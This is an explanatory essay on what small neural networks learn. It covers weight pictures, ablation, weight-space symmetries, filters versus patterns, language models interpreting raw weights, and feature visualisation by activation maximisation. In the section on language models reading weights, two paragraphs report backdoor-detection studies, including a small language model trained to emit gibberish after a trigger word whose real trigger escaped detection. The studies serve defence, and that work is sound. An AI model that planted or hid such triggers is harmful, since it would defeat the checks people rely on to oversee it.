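# What a small trained neural network represents: feature visualisation and the limits of reading learned weights

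## What is inside a small trained network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple parts of the same kind, with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples of a task. The trained network can then classify images or continue a text, although no programmer specified how. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network has learned. Some methods produce pictures, either by drawing the learned numbers as an image or by constructing an input that excites one part of the network as strongly as possible. Other methods switch a part off to see what goes wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this reveals what the network encodes and how much is meaning that people read into the pictures.

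Small networks are a good place to examine that disagreement, because a reader can follow every step of the calculation by hand.

### The digit classifier

Grant Sanderson built one such network for *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson on his mathematics channel, 3Blue1Brown, first published as a video in 2017. The network takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit and returns ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the largest number is its answer. The images come from MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

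The network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The input layer holds the brightnesses of the 784 pixels, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, and the output layer has ten units. Two layers of 16 units each lie between them, called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output. Each unit after the input layer takes in the values of all the units in the previous layer. Sanderson chose two hidden layers to suit how he wanted to explain them, and 16 units per layer because that many fitted on the screen.

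Each unit performs the same small calculation. It multiplies every incoming value by a number specific to that connection, the weight. It adds up the products, adds one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple curve:

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming values and w is the list of weights, so w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The bias is b, the curve is f, and the result a is the unit's activation, the value it passes to the next layer.

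Two important choices of f are the sigmoid and ReLU (rectified linear unit). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a total z, maps any number to between 0 and 1. It is the default in 3Blue1Brown's *network.py*, the code for the classifier. ReLU is max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. ReLU is now more common because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, which slows training. Without a nonlinear function like these, each layer would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums, so the extra layers would add nothing.

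Take a unit with just three inputs: three pixels, one above another. Let the weights be −2, 4 and −2, and the bias −1. A thin horizontal stroke crosses the middle pixel, so the brightnesses are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Then

z = (−2 × 0.1) + (4 × 0.9) + (−2 × 0.2) − 1 = 2.0

With ReLU the activation is 2.0, and with the sigmoid it is about 0.88. If all three pixels are instead 0.9, as in the middle of a solid white patch, the products −1.8, 3.6 and −1.8 cancel, leaving only the bias, so z = −1. ReLU then gives 0 and the sigmoid about 0.27. The negative weights make this unit respond to a thin stroke but hardly at all to a patch. If the two outer weights were zero, the stroke and the patch would produce the same activation.

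The full classifier holds this many numbers:

| Connections | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

Together that makes 13,002 numbers. The design has become a common classroom example, and the University of Oxford's lecture slides *Neural Networks* (2025) go through the same count. More than 96 per cent of the numbers are first-layer weights, each tied to one pixel, so drawing them as pictures is an obvious thing to try.

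### Training

All 13,002 numbers start out random. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* describes what happens next. The computer feeds in a training image and compares the ten outputs with the desired ones, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. It squares the ten differences and adds them up to get a measure of error. Calculus then supplies a slope for every weight: how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight moves a small step in the opposite direction,

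Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where E is the error and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Back-propagation, the procedure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out, finds all the slopes in one sweep from the outputs back towards the inputs.

The three-pixel unit serves as an example of a single training step. Suppose its activation on the thin stroke should have been 1.0 instead of 2.0. The error, defined as half the squared difference, is then 0.5. When a ReLU unit is switched on, the slope of the error for each weight is the overshoot times that weight's input, which gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become −2.01, 3.91 and −2.02, and the bias becomes −1.1. The activation then falls to about 1.81 and the error to about 0.33.

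The weight on the bright pixel changed most because each change is proportional to the input. A pixel that is black in every training image always gives an input of zero, so under this rule its weights still have their random starting values when someone reads them after training.

Sanderson's code makes these adjustments after every ten images and goes through the training set 30 times, making well over a hundred thousand small changes in total. The finished network classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly, according to 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*. But *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, reports about 90 per cent accuracy for a model with no hidden layer, which connects the pixels directly to the ten outputs. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the hidden units have learned anything interesting.

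The error measure depends only on the ten outputs, so training constrains the hidden units only through their effect on those outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues had already noted that the learning procedure must therefore determine when each hidden unit should be active, which "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Sanderson did not choose what any of his 32 hidden units would do, so he had to investigate the trained network to find out.

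### Three kinds of evidence about a unit

One way to study a unit is to look at its incoming weights. A first-layer unit has 784 of them, one per pixel, so they can be displayed as a 28 × 28 grid with one colour for positive and another for negative. Together with the bias, these weights determine the unit's response to every possible image. The weights in the second hidden layer are harder to interpret. Each unit there has 16, and they multiply the activations of other hidden units, so an investigator can learn little from them until she knows what those units do.

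A researcher can also collect inputs that activate the unit, which works at any depth. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) uses a network trained on images of digits, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units, and averages all the training images that activate a given hidden unit. Variants of this method use only the few images that activate the unit most, or construct an artificial image to activate it. This evidence is correlational. If 3s and 8s both activate a unit, it may be responding to a curve they share or to the empty space that both leave in the same corner, and the average image is consistent with both explanations.

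The remaining option is to alter the unit and see what changes. The simplest way is to switch it off, which is called ablation. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this to a network very similar to Sanderson's, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units, no biases and an accuracy of 94.6 per cent. They switched off the first-layer units one at a time by setting their incoming weights to zero. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mainly because the network then failed on most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on 1s, and removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7.

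These figures show that the network depends on unit 12, but not what unit 12 computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue for separating three questions: whether information is present in some part of a network, whether the network uses it, and what job the part does. Averaged images give evidence about whether information is present, and ablation gives evidence about whether the network uses it. The same drop in accuracy after ablation can fit several explanations of what job the unit does.

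Small effects are also ambiguous. When Meyes and colleagues removed units in pairs, some pairs reduced performance by more than the two separate removals added together, which suggests that the two units did overlapping work. Unit 6 might therefore be idle, or another unit might duplicate its work. The distribution of its weights had hardly changed from its random start, which suggests that it was idle. In 20 further networks trained from different random starts, removing a unit reduced performance more, on average, if its weight distribution had shifted more during training. But some of these networks concentrated a given digit in a few units while others spread it evenly, so findings about a particular unit, such as unit 19, apply only to one training run.

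*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Observing that an activation accompanies a behaviour supports a claim about correlation. Changing the activation supports a claim about effects, but only for the kind of change made and the inputs tried. The most persuasive cases combine the two. In a much larger network that classifies photographs of scenes, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) identifies the four units whose removal most harms recognition of ski resorts, and these units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

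### Two senses of "representation"

"Snow" in that example is a feature, meaning a property of the input that some part of a network responds to or encodes. Usage varies, and Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the possible activation patterns, which a person may not be able to interpret.

The term "representation" causes more confusion. In everyday technical use, any pattern of activations represents the input that produced it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes this as the least restrictive notion of representation, under which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, as heart rate represents excitement. By that standard, the 16 activations in Sanderson's first hidden layer represent the digit, and they did so even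 before training, when the weights were random, because they already varied with the image.

In the stronger sense, an activation represents a feature by standing for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for this. The activation must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the system must be able to misrepresent the feature.

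The last condition matters more than it may seem to. A hidden unit might become active when there is a loop at the top of the image. If a smudge on a 7 also activates it, the network may answer 9. If the unit stands for a loop, this activation is an error that explains the wrong answer. On the loose reading there is no error, because the unit carries accurate information about a different property, "loop or smudge". Baker and colleagues make the same point with electrical sockets that people see as faces. Calling the activation a mistake requires a standard for what the unit is supposed to track, and philosophers disagree about where such a standard could come from. None of the three kinds of evidence supplies it directly.

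### A guess about the hidden layers

In 3Blue1Brown's lesson, Sanderson uses layers because he hopes that each unit in the second hidden layer will respond to one of the parts by which people recognise digits. A 9, for example, is a loop above a line, and an 8 is one loop on top of another. Any roughly loop-like shape near the top of the image would activate the same unit, and the output layer would only have to combine parts into digits. Loops and lines are made of short edges, so the first hidden layer might consist of edge detectors, each a larger version of the three-pixel unit above. Sanderson leaves open whether the trained network works this way.

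There was a precedent for it. Rumelhart and colleagues had trained a network on the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or generation. When they drew the weights running from those inputs to six hidden units, one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had asked for any of this. (They had, however, shrunk every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, to make the drawing easier to interpret.)

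If the guess is right for the digit classifier, the weights of a typical first-layer unit, drawn as a 28 × 28 grid, should show a short band of positive values with negative values along its sides. The band's position or angle should differ from one unit to the next. The training procedure neither required this pattern nor ruled it out, but anyone can check for it by eye.

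## What can be read from the weights alone?

To check Sanderson's guess, we can draw each first-layer unit's 784 weights as a 28 × 28 picture. ml4a's *Looking inside neural nets*, a chapter of an online course, uses black for the lowest weight and white for the highest. A scale with one colour above zero and another below is easier to interpret, because it shows which pixels raise the unit's total and which lower it. The picture leaves out the bias, which doesn't correspond to any pixel.

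### Templates and blobs

The pictures are clearest for a network with no hidden layer, in which the 784 pixels connect directly to the ten outputs. ml4a's picture for the 0 output looks like a blurry 0 with a dark centre. Training raises this output on 0s and lowers it on other digits. The weights therefore rise for pixels on the ring, which are usually bright in a 0, and fall for pixels in the hole, which are dark in most 0s and bright in many other digits. All ten pictures look like smudged digits, much like averages of the images in each class.

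This works because handwritten 0s look alike. The same kind of network reached only 37 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The pictures of its weights were vague patches of colour, with blue around the edges for aeroplanes and ships.

Adding a hidden layer removes the templates even for digits. A weight leading straight to the 0 output affects only the score for 0, but a weight leading to a hidden unit affects all ten scores, so it has no single digit to match. When ml4a inserted a hidden layer of ten units, the pictures showed a few pseudo-digits along with half loops, diagonal lines and holes.

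A reader can learn less from the weights of Sanderson's classifier. 3Blue1Brown describes its first-layer weights as "almost random", with some loose, blobby patterns and none of the expected little edges. The network still reaches 96 per cent accuracy with these weights. It also classifies random noise as a 5 with complete confidence.

Nothing in the training procedure depends on which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way before training, the network would learn just as well, but its weight pictures would look like static. Any smoothness in an ordinary weight picture comes from the training images, in which adjacent pixels tend to be bright together. A unit whose picture looks random may still compute something quite regular, and regular-looking pictures can also be misleading.

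### Pixels that are always black

As in the training step worked through earlier, the slope for each weight is proportional to that weight's input:

∂E/∂wᵢ = δxᵢ

where δ, the unit's error signal, is the rate at which the error E changes with the unit's total z. This is why the weights of a pixel that is always black keep their random starting values. In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images. For a first hidden layer of 16 units that makes 1,072 weights that training never touches.

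The weights of pixels that are never lit in the training images keep their random starting values, and they appear in the picture at full strength, as speckle around the border. The weights of pixels lit in only a handful of images are nearly as uninformative, since each is its random starting value plus the traces of a few unusual digits. A reader cannot tell by eye which of the speckle is learned. These weights don't affect the classification of ordinary digits, because a weight multiplied by zero contributes nothing, but they do matter when a new image has a stray mark in the corner. The picture therefore shows accurately how the unit would respond to any image, but it is a poor guide to what the unit learned.

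Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, clears the border. With a decay strength λ the update becomes

Δw = −ε(δx + λw)

and for a black pixel only the second term remains, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ελ. The shrinkage of 0.2 per cent per change that Rumelhart and colleagues used for their family-tree network halves an untouched weight about every 350 changes and leaves 5 per cent of it after 1,500. The plain rule that trained the digit classifier has no such term.

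Something similar happens when two pixels always have the same brightness. Their weights receive the same update every time, so training can change the sum of the weights but not the difference, which keeps its random starting value. For such a pair, weights of 1 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 5 and −3. Neighbouring pixels in handwriting often have similar, though not identical, brightness, which is probably another source of the speckle.

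### Different weights, same function

Even a complete and noise-free set of weights is only one of many ways to write down the same network. Take a ReLU unit with two inputs, incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the inputs 1 and 0.5 its total is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and it passes 2 × 3 = 6 to the next layer. Now multiply everything on the incoming side by ten, giving weights of 20 and −10 and a bias of 5, and divide the outgoing weight by ten. The total is 20 − 5 + 5 = 20, and 20 × 0.3 is again 6. The two units agree on every input, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c. (The bias has to be scaled too. Left at 0.5, it would give a total of 15.5 and a contribution of 4.65.)

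On a shared colour scale, the second unit looks ten times as strong as the first, but the two look identical if each picture has its own scale. The overall strength of a ReLU unit's picture is therefore uninformative without the outgoing weights. It is safer to compare the products of incoming and outgoing weights, here 6 and −3. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related freedom to rescale weights in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard range during training. In these networks, the normalisation alone cancels any positive scaling of the incoming weights.

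The digit classifier uses sigmoid units, which do not allow this rescaling but do allow a change of sign. Since the sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a unit with outgoing weight v contributes

v·σ(z) = v − v·σ(−z)

Reversing the sign of all the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights, and adding v to the bias of each receiving unit, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The picture of the weights, however, becomes its negative. The three-pixel stroke detector from the previous section, with weights −2, 4 and −2, becomes a unit with weights 2, −4 and 2 that gives 0.12 on the thin stroke instead of 0.88. Whether training produces a unit that "detects a stroke" or one that "detects the absence of a stroke" depends on chance, through the starting values.

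Reordering the hidden units within a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, provided that their outgoing weights move with them. The individual pictures stay the same, but "unit 12" in one trained network need not correspond to "unit 12" in another. A layer of sixteen units has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. Counting both hidden layers and the sign changes, about 2 × 10³⁶ settings of Sanderson's 13,002 numbers compute exactly the same function.

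### Filters and patterns

Even if the symmetries are out of the way and a unit has one agreed set of weights, a large weight does not necessarily mean that the pixel carries information about whatever the unit detects. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) showed why. It was written for researchers who train linear models on brain recordings and then draw the weights on a map of the head, but the argument holds for any weighted sum.

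Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s plus unrelated interference n, so x₁ = s + n, and another picks up only the interference, so x₂ = n. The best weights for recovering the signal are 1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. If s = 3 and n = 5, the sensors give 8 and 5, and the difference is 3. The second sensor's reading carries no information about s, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's because it is used to cancel the interference.

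The weights form a filter, meaning a recipe for extracting the signal. What most people want from a picture is the pattern, meaning the way the signal shows up in the measurements. Haufe and colleagues gave a formula for converting one into the other in linear models:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here w is the filter, a is the pattern, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. If s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the divisor is 1. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which means the signal appears only at the first sensor.

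The same applies to the stroke detector's pixel weights. The negative outer weights cancel the brightness of a solid patch. They do not show that the outer pixels are black when the unit is active; in the earlier example, those pixels had values of 0.1 and 0.2. A pixel can have a small weight and still be informative if its neighbour already supplies the same information.

The weights alone give the filter, which fully describes how a first-layer unit computes its total. Calculating the pattern also requires Σ, which comes from the images, so the pattern can't be found from the weights alone. For a fixed overall brightness, the synthetic image that most excites a linear unit is the weight picture again, so it has the same limitation.

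### Training networks to have readable weights

Some researchers have changed the network instead of the way of looking at it. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced the weighted sum in the last layer with a distance. In a standard classifier each output is w·x, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Under harmonic loss, each class i has a list of weights wᵢ that the network compares directly with the input:

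dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖,  pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ(1/dⱼⁿ)

The closer the input is to a class's weights, the higher that class's probability. With two classes at distances 1 and 2 and the exponent n set to 2, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A class's probability reaches 1 when its distance falls to zero, so the weights settle near typical members of the class. Under cross-entropy the weights don't settle, because making them larger can always raise the probability a little.

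Training with harmonic loss tends to remove weights on pixels that are black in every image. A leftover weight w on such a pixel adds w² to the squared distance between its class and every image, including images that belong to the class. With cross-entropy, the weight is multiplied by zero and has no effect. Baek and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network of 784 inputs and ten outputs, trained for ten passes through the data. It reached 92.49 per cent accuracy with harmonic loss and 92.50 per cent with cross-entropy. The weights trained with harmonic loss looked like the ten digits, and most of these weights were almost exactly zero at the edge of the image.

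These weights are close to patterns in Haufe's sense, since a bright pixel in the picture for 3 is bright in a typical 3. The weights became easier to read with almost no loss of accuracy. But the network had no hidden layer, and ordinary training already produces rough templates in such networks. The MNIST test doesn't show whether harmonic loss would make hidden units like Sanderson's easier to read.

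Bilinear layers address the hidden units directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed the non-linear function and had each hidden unit compute two weighted sums and multiply them, (w·x)(v·x). The product is enough to make the layer non-linear, and it keeps the algebra simple. For a unit with two inputs, w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1),

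(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Neither row of weights on its own shows a difference of squares, but that is what the unit computes. In general, an output that adds up many such products equals xᵀBx, where B is a single symmetric table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Linear algebra splits the table into eigenvectors vᵣ, which are fixed directions in the input, with strengths λᵣ:

xᵀBx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

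For MNIST, each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be shown as a 28 × 28 picture. Its λ is how strongly a match with that picture raises or lowers the digit's score. Most of the symmetries described above don't affect B, which stays the same if the hidden units are reordered or if w is multiplied by ten and v divided by ten. Each eigenvector and its negative remain interchangeable, because squaring removes the sign.

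Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors per digit accounted for most of the network's performance, and that many of them resembled strokes or parts of digits. The eigenvectors looked cleanest when they added random noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors showed signs of overfitting to accidents of the training set. They also used eigenvectors to design patterns that made the network misclassify images. This is better evidence that they had read the weights correctly than the eigenvectors' resemblance to digits, because patterns based on a wrong reading would not have fooled the network.

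The eigenvectors are still filters, and they are perpendicular to one another by construction. If a network relied on two overlapping strokes, the pictures would therefore have to show mixtures of them. Stacked layers are harder to analyse, because two bilinear layers multiply inputs four at a time, which makes the table larger. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to simplify such stacks and applied it to a network that recognises photographed house numbers. Both approaches require training a different network, so neither makes an existing network's weights easier to read.

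### Language models as readers

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues printed the weights of small game-playing networks as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which game each network had learned. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks. It identified Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, from 17,253 weights and gave its confidence as 99 per cent. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the evidence for this ability was four correct answers about games and three about networks that draw simple shapes.

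The layout of the input made the games easier to identify from the weights. Each network takes a ten-by-ten grid with five channels, which the prompt identified as the agent, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. With 32 units in the first hidden layer, 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are each tied to a known cell and channel. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, needed only three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights leaving each cell and plot them as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a bar along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's maze is recognisable at a glance.

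Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The researchers explain that the heatmaps work because of the blank-pixel effect. A cell where an object never appeared during training gets no gradient and keeps its small initial weights, so each map roughly shows where that kind of object appeared.

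To find out whether Astra read anything more than this, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own. One was Whac-A-Mole, with nine holes in a square, where the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three attempts, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network, trained for much less time, had learned to visit only six holes. Astra picked out the same six but identified the game as a treasure hunt. In a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it described the layout well but missed that the ship was firing, and answered "Frogger" every time. It did better in one of three attempts at a shooting game in which the agent never leaves the middle row. There it inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, and concluded that they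 fired shots.

Smaller models extract less information from the same weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from an open model, which took 46 to 65 minutes to compute each one. Goworek and colleagues counted 50 correct answers in 132 attempts by the same model, compared with 17 in 116 attempts on shuffled weights. The model was getting some information from the weights, but a single correct answer is weak evidence that it did so in that case.

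Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, studied networks that played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man. It found the bytes with unusually large weights, and Kundu confirmed that they were the right ones. It then recognised Pong and Breakout largely by recalling which byte holds the ball or the paddle, which published lists give. It found the important bytes just as well for Ms. Pac-Man but recalled no list that matched them.

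Kundu also trained networks on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and padded them with unused inputs so that the networks' size would not reveal the task. In the second version of this test, Claude was right in all seven answers that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. In one correct answer, it argued that an unused input "receives no gradient" and looked for rows of weights that still resembled their random starting values. These leftover values spoil a picture of the weights for a human reader, but here they were the best clue available. Claude counted six inputs in use, which matched Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm.

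The weights can determine which outputs behave alike, however, without containing the class names, which are kept in a list outside the network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and no class names. On a CIFAR-10 network, Claude correctly separated four outputs from the other six and identified them as vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude found the group of four in its new place but still interpreted the outputs by the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. On a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, it correctly linked a green feature to one output but called that output "frog" when it was for trees. Ahmed ran most of these tests once, so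 they establish that such errors happen but not how often, though the reordering result is what one would expect when the weights contain no names.

A much larger test separates the two kinds of question. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) set Astra 1,461 problems about building, repairing and analysing small networks. Astra could write Python programs and run each network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights and the specification, including all 40 that involved reading a property of a network. When the answer to a property-reading problem depended on real data that Astra had not seen, it solved only 65 of 126. Of its 243 failures across the whole test, 241 involved weights that a network had learned from data. Astra's skill at calculation clearly did not limit it. Haufe's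 argument suggests that the gap arises partly because some facts about a trained network depend on its inputs as well as its weights.

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra, without tools, read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse on those with 3,457. This need not conflict with the Breakout result, because recognising a layout does not require following the calculation through every layer.

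In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to take in the weights of tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) with about 2,000 parameters each. It learned to multiply a row of weights by a list of inputs. But when it had to work through a whole block of such operations at once, its accuracy levelled off at 45 per cent, the same as a classifier that ignores the block's weights. When it instead did one multiplication stage at a time, with ordinary code handling the steps in between, its accuracy on unseen networks rose to 99 per cent.

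Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to answer questions about defects in weights, and tested whether it could detect backdoors, which it had not seen in training. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. When comparing a backdoored network with a clean one, the version rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93 per cent of the time for the standard attack, and 81 per cent of the time across four kinds of attack. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks. It did worst on an attack that left little trace in the part of the network where backdoors usually show, which suggests that it had learned common side effects of backdoors and not how they work.

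Goworek and colleagues got a similar result with a small language model they had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra distinguished it from a clean model in all ten attempts, because certain rare tokens (the units of text that such a model processes) had trained weights in one model but still looked freshly initialised in the other. It wrongly identified those tokens as the trigger and did not find the real one in any attempt.

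The same researchers asked Astra to write a digit classifier's weights by hand, without access to any images. Its design was close to Sanderson's guess. The first layer was meant to detect strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second to match combinations of these against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Over three attempts, the networks averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7 per cent. The hand-written networks scored between 17 and 23 per cent on 9s, which consist of a loop above a line.

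## How is a feature visualisation made, and what does the picture contain?

A unit in a deeper layer has no weights on individual pixels, so nobody can draw its weights as an image. Activation maximisation produces a picture for it anyway, by building an input that excites the unit as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and tested it on handwritten digits. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

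1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Use back-propagation to find, for every pixel, how fast the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Move each pixel a small step in proportion to its slope.
4. Apply a constraint, for instance by rescaling the whole image to a fixed length.
5. Return to step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Some constraint is necessary, because for many units a more extreme image always means a higher activation, and the search would never end. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average length of a training image, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Later work usually subtracts a penalty as well. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as

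x* = arg max [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

Here s(x) is the unit's activation on the image x. R(x) is the regulariser, which is large for images that the researcher considers unrealistic, and λ is the regulariser's weight.

The choice of s also matters. If a ReLU unit is off, a tiny change to the image leaves it off, so every slope is zero and the search can't begin. Erhan and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by maximising the unit's total before the non-linear function is applied. Classifiers have a similar problem at the output, where a function called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to 0.99 without making the image any more like the first class. Researchers therefore usually maximise the class score instead of the probability.

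### The answer for a linear unit

The three-pixel stroke detector, with weights −2, 4 and −2 and a bias of −1, is simple enough to solve completely. The slope of its total with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, whatever the image. The starting image is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 and gives a total of −3.8. Each step adds 0.1 times the slope to the image and rescales the result to length 1. The first step gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.73), with a total of −1.5, and the second gives (0.27, 0.83, 0.49), with a total of 0.8. The total levels off at 3.9, when the image is (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41).

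That image is w/‖w‖, the list of weights divided by its own length. The reason is the identity

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and x. Both lengths are fixed, so the search can only change the angle, and the cosine is largest when x points the same way as w. For a linear unit, then, all this work returns the weight picture, minus its overall strength and the bias.

Two of those pixels have negative values, which makes them darker than black. Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 would prevent this, but Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they tried it on digits. The linear case suggests one reason to be wary of this constraint. The best image then has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it shows only the signs of the weights. Units with weights (0.9, 0.05, −0.05) and (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) both give the picture (1, 1, 0), but if only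 the middle pixel is lit, the first unit's weighted sum is 0.05 and the second's is 0.3.

### Units with more than one best input

For a unit in the second hidden layer, the gradient depends on the image. If the first layer consists of ReLU units, the gradient is a weighted sum of the weight pictures of the first-layer units that are on. As the image changes, first-layer units switch on or off, which changes the sum. The search can therefore end at different pictures when it starts from different images.

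Two ReLU units are enough to see this happen. Give the first the weights (1, −1) and the second the weights (−1, 1), with no biases, and let a third unit add their outputs:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

The third unit responds to any difference between the two pixels, like an edge detector that works whichever side is bright. With pixels between 0 and 1, its best inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting from (0.6, 0.4), only the first ReLU unit is on, and the search climbs to (1, 0). Starting from (0.4, 0.6), it climbs to (0, 1). Someone who ran only the first search would conclude that the unit detects a bright left-hand pixel. Erhan and colleagues suggested that when several runs give different results, a researcher could show them all, keep the strongest or average them. Here the average is (0.5, 0.5), a flat grey on which the unit outputs zero.

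Erhan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 2.5 million distorted digits and ran the search nine times per unit, each time starting from different noise. Most runs gave roughly the same pattern, and some of the third-layer patterns looked like pseudo-digits. Results were similarly consistent for photograph patches 12 pixels square, but not for patches 20 pixels square. They suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the images were so simple.

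Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, dealt with this by optimising several images at once and adding a term that favours differences between them. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, a single run produced eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. With the extra term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A drawback of the extra term is that it can also add unrelated objects to make the images differ.

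### From static to pictures

On large image classifiers, plain activation maximisation mostly produces static. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit nevertheless responds strongly.

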